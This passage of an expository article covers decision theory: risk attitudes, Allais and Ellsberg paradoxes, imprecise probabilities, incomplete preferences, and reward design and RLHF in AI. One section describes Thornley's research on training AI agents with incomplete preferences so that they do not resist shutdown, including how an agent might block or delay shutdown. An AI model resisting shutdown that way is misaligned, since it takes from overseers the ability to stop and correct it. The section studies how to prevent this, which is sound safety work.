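Expected utility theory explains ordinary caution about money as Bernoulli did, by assuming that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin proved that this explanation breaks down for small bets. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105, whatever her wealth. If she refuses only because each extra dollar adds less utility, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any amount of money.

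For example, let her utility be 1 − e^(−0.00048x), where x is the number of dollars she wins. Winning $105 adds 0.04915 and losing $100 subtracts 0.04917, so she only just refuses the small bet. But losing $2,000 subtracts 1.61, and no prize can add more than 1. Rabin's proof covers every utility curve that fits the small refusals, because refusing the same bet at each level of wealth requires the value of an extra dollar to keep falling quickly.

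As Stefánsson explains, Rabin has similar results for people who refuse the small bet only within a limited range of wealth, which matters because one might doubt that anybody would refuse it at every level. If someone refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $125 whenever she has up to $300,000, then with $290,000 she must refuse an even chance of losing $20,000 or winning $540 billion billion. Paul Samuelson had made a related point in 1963. Someone who would always refuse an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 must also refuse a hundred such bets together, although together they yield an average gain of $5,000 and have only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money.

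A defender of expected utility theory can accept all this and conclude that refusing small bets so consistently is irrational. That is a reasonable reply, but it means the theory does not explain much of the caution people show.

### Regret and lost certainty

Defenders of Allais's preferences who want to keep expected utility theory can say that getting nothing from L1 is worse than getting nothing from L3, because you would regret giving up a sure $2,400. If these are different outcomes, the algebra above no longer produces a contradiction. Suppose utility is otherwise equal to money. L1 is then worth 2,409 before we count any regret, so you should prefer L2 if the regret is as bad as losing more than $900. L3 is worth 825 and L4 816, so you should also prefer L3 to L4.

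Comparing the options ticket by ticket complicates this explanation. On ticket 1, L3 also pays nothing, while L4 would have paid $2,400. If you regret missing what the other option would have paid on the same ticket, you have as much to regret in the second choice as in the first. You might feel less regret in the second choice if nobody told you the ticket number, because L4 also pays nothing on 66 of the 67 tickets where L3 pays nothing. Otherwise, the extra regret in the first choice must come from having turned down a certainty.

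Bradley and Stefánsson developed this idea in 2017 by extending Jeffrey's theory to propositions about what would have happened if one had chosen differently. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, how bad it is to win nothing can then depend on whether another choice would have guaranteed a prize. The Allais preferences maximise desirability in the extended theory. But as with Maurice, someone has to decide which differences between outcomes it is reasonable to care about.

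### Buchak's risk function

In *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2014), Buchak argues that expected utility theory leaves out part of instrumental rationality. Besides knowing how much they want each outcome and how likely each act is to produce it, people need to decide how far a chance of something better makes up for a risk of something worse. Expected utility theory allows only one answer, but Buchak thinks people may answer for themselves, just as they may choose their own ends.

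Her rule orders an option's outcomes from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ. Let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The option's risk-weighted expected utility is

u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

You start with the utility of the worst outcome, since you are sure to get at least that much. You then add each possible improvement in utility, weighted by r(p), where p is your chance of getting that improvement. The risk function r never decreases, and runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person's r(p) is lower than p between 0 and 1, so possible improvements count for less.

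If utility equals money and r(p) = p^1.2, the options are worth:

| | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.98801 × 2,400 + 0.26437 × 100 | 2,397.7 |
| L2 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| L3 | 0.26437 × 2,500 | 660.9 |
| L4 | 0.27401 × 2,400 | 657.6 |

The values fit the choices people commonly make. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, points out that an outcome's weight depends on both its own probability and the probability of doing strictly better. In L1, the one ticket that pays nothing takes away a certainty and has a weight of 1 − r(0.99), or about 0.0120. In the second choice, the extra losing ticket in L3 has the same probability but a weight of only r(0.34) − r(0.33), or about 0.0096.

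If utility equals money, a risk function of the form r(p) = p^k produces Allais's preferences only when k is between about 1.16 and 1.37. A more cautious function therefore does not always fit better. With r(p) = p², for example, L4 would be worth more than L3, contrary to those preferences.

The cautious traveller can use the same rule. With an exponent of 1.3, the taxi is worth 100 × r(0.8), or about 74.8, and the train is worth 75. She can therefore take the train without changing the utilities or probabilities in her table, as she wanted.

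The rule also avoids Rabin's result. With an exponent of 1.2 and utility equal to money, an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 is worth −100 + 205 × r(0.5), or about −$11, so she refuses it. She accepts an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any amount above about $2,595.

### Objections to Buchak

Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg object that money is not an outcome in the required sense. People want money for what it might bring, so even a sure million dollars is a gamble over better and worse lives. This doesn't matter in expected utility theory, because we can replace any such gamble with its average utility. But we can't do that in Buchak's theory, because the weight of each possible life depends on its rank among all the others.

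Thoma and Weisberg reworked Allais's original choices, which involve prizes of one and five million, by giving each sum a bell curve of possible utilities. They centred the curves for nothing, one million and five million at 0, 1 and 2. When the curves had a spread of 0.2 or more, no risk function of the form r(p) = pˣ produced Allais's preferences. With a spread of 0.1, exponents from 2.05 to 2.9 produced them, but a spread that small requires a person to be almost perfectly certain that her life would be better with the million than without it.

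Buchak replies first that the curves should be lopsided, because a million dollars mainly makes the worst lives less likely. With lopsided curves and a smaller gap between the utilities of one and five million, r(p) = p² produces the Allais preferences at spreads of up to 0.17. Her second reply is that people in a thought experiment are supposed to take the prizes at face value. If they do, their reasoning is sound and her rule captures it. If the prizes are really gambles, they have misapplied good reasoning. This is a persuasive defence of Allais's reasoning. But in most real decisions the prizes are gambles too, so someone following Buchak's rule has to describe the possible results in much more detail than an expected utility maximiser does. Buchak accepts this and regards it as an advantage, because the evaluation then depends on what finally matters to the person.

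Joyce explains Allais's preferences psychologically. He says that people give losses more weight than gains, and that the wording of a choice affects what they count as a loss. A guaranteed $2,400 feels like something they already own. He and Buchak both think it is irrational to be swayed in this way. Buchak replies that people can have the preferences for different reasons, and cites a small study by Adam Oliver that used health outcomes instead of money. Of 38 people, 14 showed Allais's pattern, and seven of these explained both choices. Two gave reasons like Buchak's, two gave reasons like Joyce's, and three gave a mixture.

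Joyce also argues that Buchak's rule makes people miss sure gains. Jacob values money at its face value and has r(p) = p². One bookmaker offers to sell him, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 if an event with probability 0.3 occurs. Another offers to buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. Considering each offer separately, he would pay at most 9 cents for the bet and would want at least 51 cents to sell it, so he refuses both and misses a certain 40 cents. Buchak answers that if Jacob knows about both offers, he should compare whole plans, and he will then accept both. If he doesn't know about the second offer, he misses the money because he lacks information, which doesn't make him irrational.

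This answer seems right about Jacob, but it weakens the explanation of why people refuse small bets. A hundred bets, each with an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105, are together worth about $85 to someone whose exponent is 1.2, although each alone is worth −$11. So if she expects to be offered many such bets in her life, she should plan to accept them. Refusing them is reasonable only if such bets are rare for her.

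In *On Risk and Rationality*, Armendt questions whether one risk function should govern all of a person's choices. The experiments give some reason for doubt. The opposite of Allais's pattern requires an extra losing ticket to matter more when winning is already unlikely than when it is certain. This never happens with a risk function like p^1.2, so such a function cannot describe someone who shows both patterns in different experiments.

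### Weighting outcomes or valuing chances

Suppose a person with an exponent of 1.2 is indifferent between $43.53 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. If a coin toss decides which she gets, the result is worth only about $41.50 to her under Buchak's rule. She would therefore pay up to $2 to avoid the toss, even though she finds the two options equally good.

In 2024, Bottomley and Williamson defended weighted-linear utility theory, which avoids this. Each outcome has a weight w(x) as well as a utility, and an option is worth

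[p₁w(x₁)u(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)u(xₙ)] / [p₁w(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)].

This is an average in which some outcomes count for more than their probability. If utility equals money, winning nothing has weight 1.5 and each prize has weight 1, then L1 is worth about 2,397, L2 2,400, L3 618 and L4 613.5. These values also fit Allais's preferences. The even chance of $100 or nothing is worth $40, and so is a coin toss between that gamble and a sure $40. Because the weights depend on the outcomes, a person's attitude to risk can also vary with how much is at stake. But the theory still violates independence, so its defenders have to answer the same money-pump arguments as Buchak.

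In *What is risk aversion* (2019), Stefánsson and Bradley reject a separate risk function for another reason: it treats attitudes to risk as entirely distinct from what people want. They extend Jeffrey's theory so that people can have desires about chances themselves. On average, L1 pays $9 more than L2, and L3 pays $9 more than L4. Someone has Allais's preferences if raising her chance of winning nothing from 0 to 1% bothers her more than the extra $9 pleases her, but raising it from 66% to 67% bothers her less than the $9 pleases her.

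Treating security as one of the things a person wants is perhaps the most natural way to describe someone who says she values it. She then needs no special rule for combining beliefs and desires. But this approach allows almost any pattern of preferences among gambles, unless we add limits on which attitudes to chances are reasonable. Buchak's rule is more restrictive because it requires one risk function to fit all of a person's choices.

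### Describing choices and defending them

Prospect theory also fits the Allais choices, but Kahneman and Tversky proposed it to describe how people choose, not to defend their choices. In the revised version by Tversky and Kahneman (1992), the value curve is steeper for losses from the reference point than for gains, and a separate curve turns probabilities into decision weights. On their estimates, a 99% chance of a gain has a weight of about 0.91, so raising the chance to 100% adds about 0.09, while raising it from 33% to 34% adds only about 0.005. The theory also explains why people refuse small favorable bets. If losses count twice as much as gains, someone offered bets at even odds will refuse to risk $100 to win $105, but will risk $2,000 to win any prize over $4,000.

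Prospect theory is mathematically close to Buchak's theory, since both apply a curve to the probability of doing at least as well as some outcome. But prospect theory is meant to describe how people choose, so it should include the effects of wording, as in the example of the disease that threatens 600 people. A theory of rationality like Buchak's should leave those effects out.

Buchak therefore has to explain why her risk function belongs in a theory of rationality when reference points do not. Part of her answer is that people stand by Allais's preferences when they hear the argument against them, but give up other violations of expected utility, such as intransitive preferences. The experiment by Herweg and colleagues casts doubt on that contrast. People violated transitivity intentionally more often than by mistake, as they did every other axiom tested except the one that forbids choosing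 a lottery with a worse chance of reaching every sum. If standing by a choice is evidence that it is rational, that evidence also supports some intransitive preferences, and Buchak does not want to defend those.

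## Incomplete preferences and imprecise beliefs

In Allais's choices, everyone knows how many tickets carry each prize. Often people don't know the chances, but expected utility theory still requires them to act as if they had a precise probability for every event. It also requires them to rank any two outcomes, however different. Many philosophers think a rational person can violate both requirements.

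### Thirty red balls

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are either black or yellow, in a proportion that nobody has told you. Someone will draw one ball. You choose between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV. A winning bet pays $100 and a losing one pays nothing:

| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Number of winning balls |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 30 |
| II | black | between 0 and 60 |
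| III | red or yellow | between 30 and 90 |
| IV | black or yellow | 60 |

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg reported that people very often choose I and IV, the bets whose chances of winning they know (one third for I and two thirds for IV).

No assignment of probabilities gives both I and IV the higher expected utility in their pairs. I has it only if red is more probable than black. IV has it only if "black or yellow" is more probable than "red or yellow", which requires black to be more probable than red. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because the two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow. Adding Buchak's risk function does not remove the contradiction, because with only two prizes her rule never favours the less probable way of winning.

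Ellsberg gave no counts, and described his observations as made "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions". Many of his subjects were experts. Paul Samuelson kept to Savage's axioms, Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully, and Howard Raiffa violated them and felt guilty. Savage had corrected his answers to Allais, but this time he stood by his violation. Later evidence is more mixed. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, looked for the chance of red at which people became indifferent between a bet on red and a bet on a colour of unknown frequency. The rule of treating the unknown colours as equally likely best predicted their subjects' choices, and dislike of unknown chances was a secondary effect.

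Ellsberg used the term "ambiguity" for what people dislike. Ambiguity depends on the amount, reliability and consistency of their information about the chances. Someone can think black and yellow equally likely and still have little confidence in that estimate.

### Belief as a set of probability functions

One way to represent such a state of mind is to use many probability functions at once. In Ellsberg's example, every function in the set gives red a probability of 1/3. If a function gives black a probability of x, it gives yellow 2/3 − x, and x can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Each function yields its own expected utility for a bet. If $100 has a utility of 100 and nothing has a utility of 0, the bets compare as follows:

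| Bet | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility | 0.6 × lowest + 0.4 × highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| II | 0 | 66.7 | 26.7 |
| III | 33.3 | 100 | 60 |
| IV | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Theorists disagree about how someone with such beliefs should choose. The main rules are:

- Highest minimum: choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. This selects I and IV, the common choices.
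- Weighted mix: average the lowest and the highest expected utility, with fixed weights. This selects I and IV if the lowest gets more than half the weight, and II and III if it gets less.
- Levi's rule, proposed by the philosopher Isaac Levi: an option is permissible if at least one function in the set ranks it no lower than every alternative. I is best if x is below 1/3 and II is best if x is above it, so both are permissible. The same is true of III and IV.
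- Non-dominance: an option is permissible unless some single alternative has a higher expected utility on every function. This also permits all four bets.

The last two rules therefore allow the common choices but do not explain why people prefer them. Levi adds conditions that depend on the agent's values and can narrow the choice.

Levi's rule and non-dominance always agree when there are only two options, but they can differ when there are three. Suppose you can bet on black, bet on yellow or take a sure 30. On every function, at least one of the bets is worth at least 33.3, so the sure 30 is never best and Levi's rule forbids it. Non-dominance permits the sure 30 because neither bet beats it on every function. The highest-minimum rule requires the sure 30 because each bet is worth 0 on some function.

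Another approach keeps a single function but drops additivity. *Expected Utility with Purely Subjective Non-Additive Probabilities* (Gilboa 1985), which builds on work by David Schmeidler, allows each side of an unfamiliar coin to have a probability below one half, even though one side is certain to come up.

### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that a perfect reasoner must have exact probabilities, because otherwise no acceptable rule tells her how to act. He applies this even to a case in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Imprecise beliefs may seem to be what this evidence calls for, and not just a human weakness, because it is hard to believe that a perfect reasoner would have one exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste.

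The argument uses two bets on a proposition H, such as "it will rain tomorrow". You know that you will be offered both bets, one right after the other, and that your opinion about H will not change in between. You care only about money and value every dollar equally.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |

Refusing both bets leaves you worse off than accepting both, whether or not H is true. If you have a precise probability for H, you will never prefer to refuse both, because A is attractive if that probability is below 0.6 and B is attractive if it is above 0.4. But suppose your probabilities for H range from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of A then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. Levi's rule lets you refuse A and then refuse B.

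Elga considers several ways out. You could bet according to the midpoint of your range, 0.45, but you would then value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, which is as oddly precise as the belief you were trying to avoid. Refusing A could narrow your range to probabilities of at least 0.6, but by the same reasoning, putting on a raincoat could make you more confident of rain. Or you could plan to accept B whenever you refuse A. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who refuses A and then considers B. Her options now have the same consequences as if nobody had offered her A, so he thinks rationality cannot require her to accept B in one case but not the other.

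Sally's case relies on the idea that only what she can still obtain matters. Gustafsson's money pumps rely on the same idea, which a resolute chooser rejects. Levi accepts that a rational person may refuse both bets, but it is hard to believe that refusing both is rational for someone who knows about both offers from the start and wants only money.

The highest-minimum rule does better than Elga first thought. Suppose you follow it and know you will keep following it. If you have accepted A, accepting B guarantees you $5, while refusing it leaves you with a minimum of −$5, so you will accept B. If you have refused A, you will refuse B, because its minimum is −$7.50. Your first choice is therefore between $5 and nothing, so you accept A. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his argument does not work against this rule. Chandler, in *Subjective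 Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves a more general version of the result, but also shows that Levi's rule and non-dominance still permit refusing both bets, even when the agent is certain she will remember her choices and act rationally later.

Elga replies that the highest-minimum rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid information. Suppose you can take a sure 40 or a bet that pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads. The bet's expected value is 50. Before you choose, a friend offers to tell you whether the coin "matched" a ball drawn from an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportion. Heads matches black and tails matches white. Once you hear the answer, your probability for heads depends entirely on how likely you think black was, so it ranges from 0 to 1. The bet's minimum expected value falls to 0, so you take the 40 whichever answer you hear, and you would pay up to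 10 not to hear it. This seems a serious problem for the rule, because neither answer favours heads or tails.

Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, raises a different objection to the reply on behalf of the highest-minimum rule. People with imprecise opinions waver. Asked to pay 45 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains in London on a distant New Year's Day, someone might accept on a whim and could as easily have refused. She cannot predict her answer to bet B, so she cannot take it into account when considering bet A. Mahtani thinks a better defence would explain why such people waver over isolated bets but choose consistently when they see two bets as parts of one plan. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much about rational sequences of choice. The planning defence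 looks the more promising of the two, but it is available only to those who accept that a past choice can matter after its consequences are settled.

### Better, worse, equal or none of these

Preferences can also be imprecise. *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) describes Mira, who has five marbles and five matchsticks and loves them for different reasons. She would happily give up a matchstick for a hundred marbles, but she has no preference about trading two marbles for four matchsticks. If she were exactly indifferent, the offer of a fifth matchstick would make her prefer the trade, since she always prefers more matchsticks to fewer. But she still has no preference. The conclusion of this small-improvement argument is that she neither ranks one option above the other nor finds them equally good.

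One could reply that Mira has a ranking but does not know it, or that "better" is too vague to give a definite answer in her case. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks instead that some options are "on a par", a fourth way for them to be related besides better, worse and equal. She imagines a terrible painter, clearly less creative than Mozart, who improves in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang argues that no small step could turn two artists who can be compared into two who can't, so Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared, even if neither was more creative and they were not equally creative. However, similar reasoning about small steps seems to prove that no one ever becomes bald. *Hard Choices Made Harder* distinguishes parity, which holds between the options themselves, from ambivalence, which is a state of the chooser's mind.

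Whatever explains the gaps in Mira's preferences, if they can be filled consistently, as Jeffrey requires, we can represent her by the set of all acceptable ways of filling them, much as a set of probability functions represents imprecise belief. Suppose a matchstick is worth 1 to her, and a marble is worth anything from 1/3 to 3. She prefers one option to another only if it is better at every value in that range. Trading two marbles for four matchsticks gains her 3.33 if a marble is worth 1/3, but loses her 2 if it is worth 3, so she has no preference. Adding a fifth matchstick still leaves her with a loss of 1 if a marble is worth 3, so she still has no preference.

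### Take the sugar

Gaps in preference cause trouble when chance is involved. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, posed a puzzle that we can apply to the person who cannot rank law against music, even with an extra dollar on either side. A coin toss decides her career, and she chooses how:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | law | music |
| Sweetened | music and $1 | law and $1 |

She does not prefer music and a dollar to law if the coin lands heads, or law and a dollar to music if it lands tails. She knows that once she has seen the coin, she will not prefer what the sweetened option gave her, so it seems she may choose the plain one. But if she looks at each prospect as a whole, the sweetened option gives her the same chance of each career plus a dollar, so it seems she must take it.

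Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue for the sweetened option. They deny that she may always adopt attitudes she knows she will have later. If she bets on a coin toss to win a dollar, for example, she knows that she will care afterwards which way she bet, but she should be indifferent now. They say the sweetened option also compares well on the things she cares about, because it offers more money and her work is likely to be just as fulfilling.

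Their more formal argument shows that she should not care which career goes with heads. Suppose that an apple and an orange are incomparable for you but poison is worse than both. Three states are equally likely:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | apple | orange | poison |
| Second gamble | poison | orange | apple |
| Third gamble | orange | poison | apple |
| Fourth gamble | orange | apple | poison |

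Each gamble differs from the one above it only by swapping poison with a fruit between two equally likely states. Those swaps involve no hard comparison, so you should be indifferent to them. By transitivity, you are then indifferent between the first gamble and the last. Both give poison in state 3, so by the sure-thing principle you can ignore that state, and you are therefore indifferent to swapping the apple and the orange. By the same reasoning, she is indifferent to swapping law and music in the plain career option. After that swap, the sweetened option is better however the coin lands.

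The argument will not persuade people who reject the sure-thing principle because of the Allais paradox. But the simpler point about money and fulfilment doesn't depend on that principle, and it makes refusing the dollar hard to justify.

### The Hard Game

In Lederman's puzzle, Mira can keep what she has or play the Hard Game, which is decided by a coin toss. On heads she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. Swapping the heads and tails outcomes would not change the puzzle. Mira does not prefer either outcome to what she has. She values each extra marble as much as the last, and the same is true of matchsticks. She neither likes nor dislikes gambling. These assumptions lead to two conflicting arguments.

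On average, the game gives Mira one marble and one matchstick, which she would gladly accept for certain. But a principle that Lederman calls Negative Dominance counts against playing. Under this principle, if someone prefers one gamble to another, she must prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. If Mira wants neither prize more than what she has, it is odd for her to want a coin toss between them.

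Independence favours playing, even without the assumption that only averages matter:

1. Mira is indifferent between what she has and a fair toss for gaining or losing four matchsticks. The same is true of marbles. By independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and a draw with four equally likely results: gain four matchsticks, lose four matchsticks, gain four marbles or lose four marbles.
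2. Improve the two bad results. When she loses four matchsticks, give her four marbles, and when she loses four marbles, give her four matchsticks. She now prefers the draw to what she has.
3. In half the cases, she gains four marbles and loses either four matchsticks or none, which is as good as losing two. In the other half, she gains four matchsticks and loses four marbles or none. By independence, the draw is as good as the Hard Game.

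In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) proves the conflict more generally and constructs a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence. Those who represent Mira's preferences by a set of utility functions cannot accept this theory, because the game is better according to every function in the set. If a marble is worth m matchsticks, the game gains her the equivalent of 1 + m matchsticks on average.

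Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance. They compare a job paying $160,000 with 35 days of holiday to a gamble with an even chance of a job paying $100,000 with 55 days or one paying $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, less of each good than the first job offers, so someone who values each good evenly could prefer the first job to the gamble while being unable to rank it against either job in the gamble. Lederman replies to such reasoning that averages leave out how the goods are combined. In the Hard Game, Mira gets a lot of one good only when she loses some of the other. That describes the game fairly, but it is less clear why it should matter to someone who values each good evenly and doesn't mind risk. The case for Hare's dollar is firmer, because the dollar improves each career, while no prize in the Hard Game improves on what Mira has.

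### Shutting down an AI agent

Thornley has proposed training AI agents to have incomplete preferences so that they do not resist being shut down. Such an agent would have preferences only between courses of events in which it runs for the same length of time. It might prefer making more money to less before a shutdown on Tuesday, but have no preference between a shutdown on Tuesday and one on Friday. If it were instead indifferent between the two days, a slightly larger profit by Friday would give it a reason to block Tuesday's shutdown. It has no such reason if its lack of preference persists when one option is slightly improved. In 2024, Thornley and colleagues tested a training method on simple agents that collected coins in a grid and could press a button to delay shutdown. The reward shrank when an agent kept choosing the same running time, and the agents learned to vary it at random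 while still collecting coins efficiently. These agents had no understanding of shutdown, so the result is little evidence about whether the method would work on capable systems. Another objection, based on the argument of *Why Not Subagents*, is that an agent with incomplete preferences can gain by committing in advance to fill the gaps, and might then acquire a preference about when it stops. Thornley's policy for avoiding money pumps is meant to remove that incentive. The proposal also needs a rule for uncertain prospects, since most actions only change the chance of shutdown at various times, and such rules are contested, as Hare's and Lederman's puzzles show.

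### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Even a set of probability functions covers only the possibilities that someone has considered. Richard Bradley thinks the classical theory is essentially right for agents who are aware of every relevant possibility and have precise opinions about all of them, but that agents can be rational without meeting these conditions.

In Savage's theory, a missing possibility affects the whole model. The traveller's table has two states, a clear road and a jam, and three outcomes, so she has 3² = 9 acts to rank. A colleague then mentions that the police sometimes close the motorway, which could leave her stuck in the taxi overnight. With three states and four outcomes, there are 4³ = 64 acts, and her old preferences rank only nine partial acts, which don't specify what happens if the motorway is closed. She cannot use conditionalisation to work out what to believe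 now, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities she already had. She could have included a state called "something I have not thought of", but she could not have said what would happen in it if she took the taxi.

In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, under which a person who becomes aware of a new possibility lowers the probabilities of the old ones but keeps their ratios unchanged. For example, a traveller might assign a probability of 0.8 to a clear road and 0.2 to a jam. If she then realises that the road could be closed and assigns that a probability of 0.1, the other two become 0.72 and 0.18, so a clear road is still four times as likely as a jam. The rule does not determine what probability she should assign to the new possibility.

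Steele and Stefánsson argue that becoming aware of a new possibility can reasonably change the old ratios. A man sees his partner enter a friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. He thinks it three times as likely that they are having an affair as that they are just good friends. Someone then suggests that they are planning a surprise party for him, which had not occurred to him. He should now think friendship more likely relative to an affair, because there is an innocent explanation for the secrecy, but the rule would keep the ratio at three to one.

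A defender can restrict the rule to new possibilities that do not affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other. The rule would then still cover the closed motorway, unless the police close it mainly on days when there would otherwise be a jam. But the traveller has to judge whether they do, and her old probabilities cannot help because they did not include the closure.

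## Utility and preference in the design of AI systems

The traveller already had preferences and beliefs when she made her decision. The designer of a self-driving taxi has to give it equivalents, along with a rule for choosing. The best-known rule comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, in which a rational agent acts to achieve the best expected outcome. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, find that AI researchers use "rational" in several other ways, but expected utility is usually their starting ideal.

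### Reward as utility over time

A taxi makes many choices in a row, and each affects the situations it meets later. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, extends expected utility to such sequences. At each step the system is in some state s and takes some action a, and the designer's reward function R assigns a number to that pair. (A state here is the system's current situation, which its actions can change, so it is not a state in Savage's sense.) The total, called the return, is

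R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …,

where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 for delivering a passenger is worth 7.29 when it is three steps away and about 5.9 when it is five steps away. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected return.

Rewards play the role of preferences here, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another play the role of beliefs. But the system does not need to know those probabilities. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the older methods of dynamic programming require them in advance, whereas reinforcement learning can estimate the value of each action from sampled transitions. A taxi trained this way might choose well without any estimate of how likely a traffic jam is.

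In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what conditions goals must meet for this to be true. They treat a goal as a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, or finite sequences of observations and actions. If the relation satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, every history has a utility, and we can define the reward for each step as the utility it adds. But that reward may depend on the whole history so far, and designers normally want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

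For that, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, and A and B two histories that might follow it. In terms of utility, the axiom requires

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and does not depend on A or B. An earlier step can therefore shrink the difference between two continuations, but can never reverse it. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward represents a preference relation if and only if the relation satisfies all five axioms, with a discount that may vary from step to step.

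### A goal that no such reward expresses

Some simple goals violate the fifth axiom. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney et al., 2021) gives the example of always moving in the same direction on a grid, where any of the four directions will do. For a smaller example, suppose a robot comes to two junctions, and reaches the second whichever way it turns at the first. We want it to turn the same way at both. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for turning left and right at the first junction, and L₂ and R₂ the discounted rewards at the second.

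- Two left turns must beat right then left, so L₁ + L₂ > R₁ + L₂, and therefore L₁ > R₁.
- Two right turns must beat left then right, so R₁ + R₂ > L₁ + R₂, and therefore R₁ > L₁.

No numbers satisfy both conditions. The designer can avoid the conflict by including the robot's previous turn in the description of its state, much as Broome made Maurice's preferences consistent by including what he had turned down in the description of each option. In practice, however, each added detail multiplies the number of states, so the robot has less experience of each one to learn from.

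More memory does not help when a goal violates independence. Suppose a taxi firm wants to earn as much as possible while keeping the chance of an accident on each shift at or below 1%. Plan A earns £200 at a risk of 1%, and plan B earns £300 at a risk of 1.5%, so the firm prefers A. If a coin toss decides whether the taxi goes out, the risks fall to 0.5% and 0.75%, both within the limit. The firm then prefers B, because it earns £150 on average and A earns £100. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints can conflict with the axioms. A defender of expected utility will tell the firm to put a price on accidents, as a designer does by choosing a penalty. That advice is coherent, but it changes the firm's goal.

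Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, generalised the point to systems with several rewards, such as one for safety and one for speed. A single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on these rewards only if it is a weighted sum of them. This result is related to Harsanyi's theorem, and it means that a single reward cannot give safety absolute priority over speed. They also found that a Markov reward typically cannot express the requirement that a system should always be able to return to the start, which concerns what the system could have done as well as what it did.

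*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a reward can always make a single fixed policy optimal, by giving +1 for every action the policy recommends and −1 for every other. To write such a reward, the designer must already know the right action in every state. Skalse and Abate add that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so a reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

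Researchers have since looked for richer ways to state goals. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that rewards made up of several numbers can pick out any non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) studied systems that include a running total of past reward in their state, so they can aim to keep that total within a range. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the syntax of a language. A reward of 7 means nothing until we say which preferences it helps to express, and different formal languages for goals suit different purposes.

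### Learning a reward from comparisons

Nobody knows how to write down a reward function that identifies good answers to arbitrary questions, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which became the standard way of shaping language models, relies on such preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Further training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted reward, while a penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour.

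The link between choices and rewards is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. In the notation of Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the probability that someone prefers answer y to answer y′ is

P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))),

where r is the reward. If the rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. With a gap of 1.1, the better answer wins about 75% of the time, and with a gap of 2.2, about 90%.

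The zero of this scale is arbitrary, as with von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, but the size of a gap depends on how consistently people choose one option over the other, not on their attitudes to gambles. The gap can therefore misrepresent how much people care. If nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, the estimated gap is large, although nobody may care much about the mistake. The gap is zero if people are evenly and passionately divided over a question of life and death.

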